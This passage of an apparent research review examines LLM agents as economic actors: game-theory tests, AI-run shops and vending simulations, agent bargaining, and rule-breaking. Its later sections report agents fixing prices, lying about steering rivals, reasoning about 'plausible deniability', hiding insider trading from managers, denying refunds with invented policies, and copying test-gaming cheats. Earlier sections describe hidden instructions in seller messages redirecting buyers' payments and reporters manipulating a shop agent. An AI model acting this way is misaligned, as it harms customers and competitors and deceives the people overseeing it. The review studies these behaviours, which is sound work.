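For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate equilibrium play, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate, choosing a move with the highest expected payoff against the equilibrium strategy in 99.1% of its decisions. Two years earlier, GPT-4 Turbo had been guessing on simpler problems.

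Equilibrium play in such games usually requires some randomness, since an opponent can exploit a player who always bluffs with the same hand. The strongest models hardly randomised, but the researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this if the model's other moves followed the equilibrium. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close the models came to perfect play in them.

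The models were worse at working out how a particular opponent played. In one experiment, they played against simple programs instead of other models. When the researchers disclosed the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as possible. Without that information, GPT-5.4 achieved 81% of the possible gain over the worst reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 71%. Each match lasted only one deal, so the models had little opportunity to learn.

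### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theory describes how far a player thinks ahead about other players. A level-0 player doesn't think about them. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

The standard example is a "beauty contest" in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might pick 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the equilibrium. People choose about 37 on average in the first round, so most think only one or two steps ahead.

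*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether language models play like this. The study used one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It covered 360 combinations of model size, output randomness, numerical precision, task wording, and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. The models played the beauty contest once and a public goods game over ten rounds. Teo also ran the public goods game with punishment, which belongs with the evidence on penalties.

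In the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing. People typically begin by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

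At every size, the models' average contributions rose slightly from round to round. When Teo told them what others were contributing on average, the larger models matched it more closely, and the largest matched it about as closely as people do. The largest instruction-trained model also contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it still contributed in a known final round. Teo concludes that the models are "static" level-k players, which recognise a type of game, retrieve a suitable level of reasoning and don't revise it during play.

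The result on contributions is fairly strong, since it held across hundreds of combinations. The evidence linking model size to depth of reasoning is much weaker. Guesses in the beauty contest fell with model size only when Teo excluded two of the six sizes, and the remaining four would appear in that order by chance one time in 24. The largest model always guessed 44.4, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it may have reasoned two steps from a different starting point.

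Newer models can reason much further when told how many steps their opponent reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models at depths of one to ten steps, in games where each depth leads to a different move. In one game, a player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and earns a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68 and a level-2 player for 66. When told the opponent's level, three of the models made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about half, usually because it stopped one step short.

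When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, accuracy fell below 3% for all four in a bargaining game but stayed above 80% in the game just described. A negotiating agent normally has to make this inference too, because suppliers don't announce how many steps ahead they are thinking.

Teo's finding about the last round doesn't hold for all larger models. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which betraying the other player always earns more in that round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

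A player who cares only about points should betray in the last round, so Claude's behaviour would be irrational for such a player but rational for one who also values fairness. Affonso notes that the model's reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply the end-of-game logic. Either way, a company cannot count on this cooperation lasting. Cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's rose.

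### Goals or imitation?

Researchers disagree about whether consistent choices show that a model has goals. Some studies have found that a language model's choices between outcomes fit a coherent set of utilities, which differs from model to model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) note in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that these utilities often include preferences the developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Economics textbooks don't teach this prejudice, but models could have learned it from other text in their training data.

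Models may instead be imitating what they have read. Hadfield and Koh point out that the training data include economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave, so a model could give the textbook answer without having any preferences. Zhang and Sarkar cite two findings from 2026 that support this. Models did far worse when researchers replaced famous games with randomly generated ones, and they kept playing the famous strategy after changed payoffs had made it wrong.

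*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests imitation more directly and reaches the conclusion in its title. It tells the model about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, but says that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a lottery that pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a safe payment, which may be as low as 5. A model that takes 5 Tenits gives up half the money to copy a preference that makes no sense. The safe payments also include 5 Tanas, to separate imitation from caution.

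GENSTRAT is the best evidence that the leading models do more than imitate. They had never seen its games, so they could not have remembered the solutions, yet they played almost perfectly where their play could be checked. This shows that they can pursue a goal well, but it does not show that they have goals of their own, because they were instructed to maximise chips.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences that models show in choice tests also motivate them on realistic tasks. The reward for good work was an outcome that the model had rated highly in the choice tests. They conclude that coherent preferences in choice tests are no evidence that the same preferences motivate a model elsewhere. This weakens the case for deterring agents with fines. The experiment is limited, though, because a reward promised in a prompt may have little effect on a model that has no way to receive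 it, whereas a trading agent's losses affect the results it is trying to improve.

On either view, the wording of a prompt can distort an agent's choices. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel afraid, it stopped gambling, and when they prompted it to feel angry, it accepted more bets that it should expect to lose. Reasoning seemed to make models more susceptible, because they reasoned towards whatever the emotion suggested. A company is unlikely to prompt its purchasing agent this way, but the people who write the emails and web pages it reads might.

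For legal purposes, it may not matter whether the goals are genuine, since the agent Nerantzi and Sartor describe need not be conscious. An agent that reliably imitated a profit-seeker would avoid an expected fine just as a real one would. But the imitation may break down in situations unlike those in the training data, and a novel penalty could well be one.

### The assumptions of the *machina economica*

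The first assumption, that the agent can predict outcomes and judge how well they serve its goals, has the best support. Leading models clearly do this in games with explicit rules. They are weaker at predicting opponents they know little about, who are common in markets.

The evidence for a single utility function is much weaker. Transitive choices between portfolios are consistent with one, but nobody has shown that a model applies the same function to portfolios, suppliers and staff, or keeps it when the wording changes. Expected-utility maximisation is a reasonable approximation of how reasoning models choose when the odds are known, but it is doubtful that this holds when the odds are unknown.

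The assumption about money is the hardest to confirm. All 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested preferred higher returns, other things being equal, but a preference between two portfolios on paper does not establish a standing aim to make money and avoid losing it. A general-purpose model seems to acquire that aim mainly from its instructions. Fine-tuning can also install a chosen attitude to risk, and could presumably strengthen a profit goal. Trading firms would have the most obvious reason to try this.

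## How do AI agents perform when they run a business or trade with one another?

By July 2026, the best AI agents could run a simulated vending business for a year and end with about 22 times their starting money. Agents running physical shops have done much worse. One in Anthropic's office lost money before it improved, and neither a San Francisco store nor a Stockholm café run by agents had turned a profit by the autumn of 2026. Agents that bargain with one another close deals easily, but the person represented by the weaker model tends to get worse prices.

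### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Because the profit goal was explicit, the shop was a fair test of whether an instruction is enough to make a general-purpose model seek profit.

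The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web for products and email Andon Labs to order goods or hire someone to restock the fridge. It could also keep notes on its cash and plans, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to a little under $800.

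Many of the mistakes were basic. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in its balance. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods. When one of them questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, the agent said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

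Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, its training overrode the goal in the prompt. The agent gave money away to people who asked for it, which casts doubt on any plan to influence agents through their costs.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a better-run business. Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) had a browser, customer records and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They could also collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London, and it had far fewer loss-making weeks.

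Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to new procedures. The agent now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic. Some of the improvement came from staff growing tired of pestering the agent for discounts.

A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. One message to the shopkeeper gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is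 $63.55 too small.

The agents also ran into legal trouble unintentionally. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. The chief executive drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with both sides settling any difference from the market price in cash. A 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and the agent cancelled the plan only after another employee mentioned the law. The shopkeeper separately offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

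Outsiders were harder on the system than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic lent it to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A later Andon Labs agent held up better when about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick it (Fortune, 2026). It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that described a request as officially approved. Its rejection of the letter is more interesting, because the 2025 shopkeeper had also refused to order harmful goods.

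### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the first version, from early 2025, some models began to act incoherently partway through a run. One stopped trading and, when the simulation kept charging it the daily fee, tried to report the charge to the FBI.

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers through web searches, negotiates with them by email, and stocks and prices the machine. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it pays $2 a day to operate and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or send something worse than they promised, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes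 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than fit in the model's context window, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* defines a model's score as the money in its account at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, finished with just under $5,500. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000 a few months later. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about double the Gemini score of eight months earlier, but the two results may not be strictly comparable because TechRepublic describes the simulated year as a competition between models.

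Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, and Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. Andon Labs calculated the figure from earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, and a real shopkeeper might well earn less.

Newer models do not always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, earned less than its predecessor. Andon Labs also found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models. The model's honesty may have reduced its earnings, but hostile agents could also exploit it more easily, which would lower its score whether or not it was honest.

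In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and each aims to make more money than the others. In the July contest, Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke agreements far more often than either rival did. Few firms have a market to themselves, so such a contest is closer to ordinary business than a solo run.

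### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an AI agent named Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card, a $100,000 budget and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

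The founders were right. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. A reporter from the news site SFGATE, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday and found no other customers. The shop stocked board games, random paperbacks and soap dispensers, but very little food or drink. Some of the $40,000 must have gone on opening costs, which any new owner would have had to pay.

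Luna had trouble remembering things, as the simulated agents do. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written itself. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If that is accurate, the shop's results are a poor measure of what Luna can do alone, and could either overstate or understate it.

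Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) gives undated figures of just over $5,700 in sales and less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the rest had gone on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

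Mona's purchases suggest that it doesn't understand the kitchen well. It ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches. It also told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had arranged.

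Many new shops run by people lose money in their first six months, and Andon Labs has no similar human-run shop for comparison, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI agent managed the shop badly. Its errors are better evidence, because an ordinary manager would not have ordered the eggs.

### Bargaining between agents

A sale creates value when the buyer wants the item more than the seller does. Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept anything above $30, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Economists call the $70 difference the surplus. The price determines only how the two share it. At $65 each gains $35, whereas at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $62. Researchers can therefore study whether agents complete the sales that create a surplus separately from who gets it.

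Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. A program picked agents at random to take turns in a Slack channel, where they could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents wrote their offers in ordinary sentences, with no fixed format, and did not consult the employees once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods.

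Anthropic ran the market four times, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run. In two runs, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the rest had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

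These price differences came at the other side's expense. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did, so the buyer paid for the seller's extra $27. The additional deals, by contrast, could have left both parties better off.

Participants who got worse deals did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company whose purchasing agent is weaker than its suppliers' agents might overpay for years without anyone complaining.

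Even agents running on the strong model made odd choices. One Opus agent advertised for a bicycle and announced in the same message that it had up to $100 to spend, which told sellers how much they could ask for. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. But this was a friendly market among volunteer colleagues, and aggressive bargaining might matter more between companies.

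Larger simulated studies suggest that other factors also affect the result. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues gave buying agents a budget and told selling agents the wholesale cost of each product. Stronger models again won better terms, but some buyers exceeded their budget and some sellers accepted less than cost. Separate software with fixed price limits could block these errors.

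### Choosing among many sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulation built by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft in which buyers, as in a real market, have to find sellers before bargaining with them. Each customer has an agent that looks for a restaurant or building contractor to meet the customer's particular needs, and each business has its own agent. The customer's agent searches, exchanges messages with some of the businesses and receives proposals that list what each would supply and at what price. It accepts a proposal by paying.

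The researchers wrote the customers' preferences themselves, so they could measure welfare exactly. For each customer, they subtracted the price from the value of a purchase that met the stated needs, then added up the results. The best models came close to the highest possible total when the search gave them suitable businesses. With more realistic searches and more options to consider, they did much worse, partly because they contacted few of the businesses they found.

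Every model also tended to take the first proposal it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. An agent loses almost nothing by waiting for two more offers, unlike a busy person, who might reasonably accept the first decent one. If companies' purchasing agents behaved like this, suppliers would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better products. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may be less prone to this, though in the 2026 tests of portfolio choice, the order of the options still affected what models chose.

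Some of the weaker models also followed instructions that a business had hidden in its messages to the customer's agent. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the manipulation.

### From a simulation to a firm

The simulated vending machine always has passers-by, and their demand follows a formula that the agent can learn by trying different prices. Luna and Mona had to work out what people in one neighbourhood wanted to buy, and they have mostly failed. This difference in demand probably explains more of the gap between simulated and real results than differences between the models do, although the shops also opened with weaker models than the one that set the July record.

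The adversaries also differ. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers written in advance, while the *Wall Street Journal* reporters could watch what worked on the agent and try something new the next day, as fraudsters would.

An average score can also hide a failed run. Four runs that ended with $14,000 and one that ended with nothing would average $11,200, almost exactly what Opus 5 scored. A researcher can accept one failure in five, but a firm gets only one run. A firm could also lose more, because the simulated business can lose only the money in its account, whereas a real company might be sued over a contract or give a customer food poisoning.

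Firms rarely have a goal as clear as the year-end balance, and an owner may leave staff or reputation out of the instructions. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale when the agent bought a duplicate snowboard. It had correctly inferred its owner's taste from an interview of less than ten minutes, but had no information about what he already owned.

A model may act differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that people can separate a video game from real life, but that nobody has established that models separate benchmarks from real operations in the same way. This could raise or lower a model's scores. It might bargain more ruthlessly if it treats the suppliers as fictional, or more scrupulously if it predicts that researchers will read the transcript.

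### Which tasks agents do reliably

Since at least late 2025, agents have reliably found suppliers, corresponded with them and closed small sales. They also set sensible prices when they can see the cost of each item and a procedure makes them check it. They are much less reliable at resisting a persistent customer, keeping to a policy they wrote weeks ago, or judging what a shop can use and what its customers will buy. An owner could reasonably let an agent reorder drinks within a budget, but should not yet let it choose the products for a new shop unless someone reviews the orders.

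AI agents have improved quickly where developers could add a tool or a rule. Anthropic's shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within the year, and profits in simulations doubled over the following months. The agents' memory and practical judgement seem to have improved more slowly, since those running shops in 2026 forgot their own rules and bought useless stock, much as the first one had.

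The most important change for the law is in how the models treat money. In early 2025, an agent with explicit orders to make a profit gave its stock away to colleagues who asked politely. By July 2026, a model from the same developer was earning record sums in simulation and breaking agreements with its competitors to do it. Nerantzi and Sartor assume that an agent will try to gain money and avoid losing it. That describes the later model fairly well, at least in a game about money, though it was a poor description of the earlier agent.

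## Do profit-seeking agents break rules when it pays?

In simulations, agents with a profit goal have fixed prices, lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds, though nobody told them to. The evidence is strongest for high prices, but the size of the effect depends on how many sellers compete and how each sets up its agent. It is less clear that breaking rules earns an agent more money. None of the studies documents an agent in a real business choosing an illegal way to reach a lawful goal.

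### Instructions, errors and chosen means

An agent may break the law because a person tells it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. An agent may also break the law by mistake, as the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop did when it drafted the illegal onion contract. Or it may pick an unlawful method because it predicts that this will serve a lawful goal, as Nerantzi and Sartor's trader does when it learns to spoof. This section is about the third case, in which the agent picks the unlawful method itself.

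It can be hard to tell whether cheating was an agent's idea or its principal's. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes the same research, which comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could delegate the task to AI, especially if they only had to set a high-level goal. A manager who sets a profit target and asks no questions may be hoping that the agent will cheat.

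### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a day at a high price and €6 a day at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns €15 for one day, before the rival cuts its price too. The seller gains €5 that day but loses €4 on each day of the price war that follows, so even a two-day war makes undercutting unprofitable. If both sellers expect such a war, they may keep the price high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it usually doesn't cover tacit collusion.

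Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to do this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each possible price will earn in each situation. The situation here is the set of prices that all the sellers charged recently. After each period, the program updates one entry:

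new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program set, and π is the profit it just made. The last term is the program's estimate of the most it can earn from the new situation, s′, and δ is the weight on future profit. The learning rate, α, controls how much one result changes the estimate. Because of the last term, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a situation in which it earns less.

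Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment with pricing programs that started with no information about the market, could not communicate and had no instruction to collude. Prices typically settled somewhat below the level a monopolist would choose but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This pattern suggests collusion, whereas high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. Collusion weakened as sellers were added but remained substantial with three or four.

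The programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take decades to complete that many, so sceptics had good reason to doubt that the result would matter in practice.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw its costs, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

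Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and nearly as much profit as a monopolist would make.

The agents' notes suggested a reason. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent set higher prices. This is much better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that concern about price wars can change the price. They got similar results with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the paper.

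Agents may set some high prices by mistake, at least at first. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in the same market, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Three of five pairs settled into collusion within 23 periods, while the other two stayed above the monopoly price and earned less than they could have. New agents also started near the price ceiling shown in their prompt, so they may have been anchoring on that number.

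Most of these experiments use identical agents, which makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long-term goals priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them had a short-term goal, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Adding a third seller unexpectedly raised the figure to 36%, but with five sellers it was 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

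Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how the seller connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs eventually drove prices down close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves if they saw the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and set a new price every period. When they saw a summary of their own profits and revised their plan every 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

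Agents like these probably don't break any rule, because they never make an agreement. Schwartz (2026) argues that even simple programs that copy competitors' prices can collude by accident, and that antitrust law doesn't reach such collusion. By contrast, American cases on pricing software accuse competing companies of using software that collects their confidential data and recommends prices, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. One example is the government's case against the rental-software firm RealPage. Some American states have begun to legislate on pricing algorithms, but for now a company may often lawfully keep the extra profit from tacit collusion.

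### Cartels by email

Agents that can write to each other may explicitly agree to fix prices, which competition law forbids. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated sellers could exchange messages but were not prompted to cooperate. In one case, they agreed at the outset to fix prices. In another, one seller kept testing a higher price and the others followed.

In the Arena, Andon Labs' vending contest, Claude Opus 4.6 also coordinated prices with its competitors in February 2026. Futurism reported that it had sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs in which the newer Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of the proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

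In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct based more on how easy it is to detect than on how much harm it does. If that is right, the risk of detection could deter the model from some misconduct, but less so from forming cartels, which are hard to detect.

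In the July 2026 contest, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times counts 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. This count is a poor measure of lawbreaking, because the law forbids making a price-fixing agreement in the first place. An agent that secretly undercuts the cartel is dishonest to the other members but benefits its customers.

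It is also doubtful that the misconduct paid. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) attributes Opus 5's record score to lies and broken deals with competitors. But according to TechFeed's more detailed account, Opus 5 set the record while running a machine alone. In the contest, it made about $7,000 and came second to Sol, which made about $7,400. Fable 5 had also finished behind GPT-5.5, which refused to join any cartel. A seller outside a cartel can profit by undercutting its members, so refusing to join may be profitable as well as lawful.

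### Deception and illegal trading

In the best-known simulation of illegal trading, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as an autonomous trader in 2023. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) recount in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that GPT-4, under pressure from its manager to perform, traded illegally on inside information and then hid its reasoning when it wrote its report. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made the deception less common but did not eliminate it.

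GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Okamoto and colleagues tested the idea on twelve newer models acting as purchasing advisers, which usually broke the rule openly instead of hiding it. The difference may come from the task, since a purchasing assistant that recommends an uncertified supplier has less reason to hide its choice than a trader who has committed a crime.

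Trading programs can also collude without using language. Fortune (2025) reports a study from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which trading programs fixed prices in simulated markets. Hadfield and Koh explain that random price movements sometimes make an aggressive trade lose money, and the program then stops trying such trades before it can learn that they are usually profitable. If every program does this, they all trade cautiously and share the profit as a cartel would, even though each has only misjudged which trades are profitable.

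The widest survey of business misconduct by AI agents comes from Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs. They had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending business, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). Some ran alone, and others shared a market with three competitors they could email. The models were told to maximise profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

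Agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal variation in the product, invented company policies to avoid handling returns, and colluded on prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another undercutting it. The agents also had to pay for their own computation, so considering a complaint carefully cost money. In their logs, they went from weighing refund requests to dismissing most of them, often without review. This is some of the clearest evidence that a cost can change an agent's conduct, though here the change was for the worse.

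Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, attributes very similar findings to a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. In Nair's account, agents in commercial simulations misrepresented defects, made up company policies and coordinated prices without being told to. This is probably Soltes and Jung's research attributed to another institution, so it would be unwise to count it as independent confirmation.

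Soltes describes the misconduct as deliberate, citing the agents' reasoning, and the logs show agents connecting a refusal with higher profits. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, so a log is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one condition and measures the effect.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments of this kind to study whether agents learn from each other to cheat. Vaid preregistered them all, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

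Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to report any task it could not complete. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated.

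Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent how to cheat. Both probably contribute. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had no example to copy. But many agents copied cheats marked as rejected, which can hardly count as permission.

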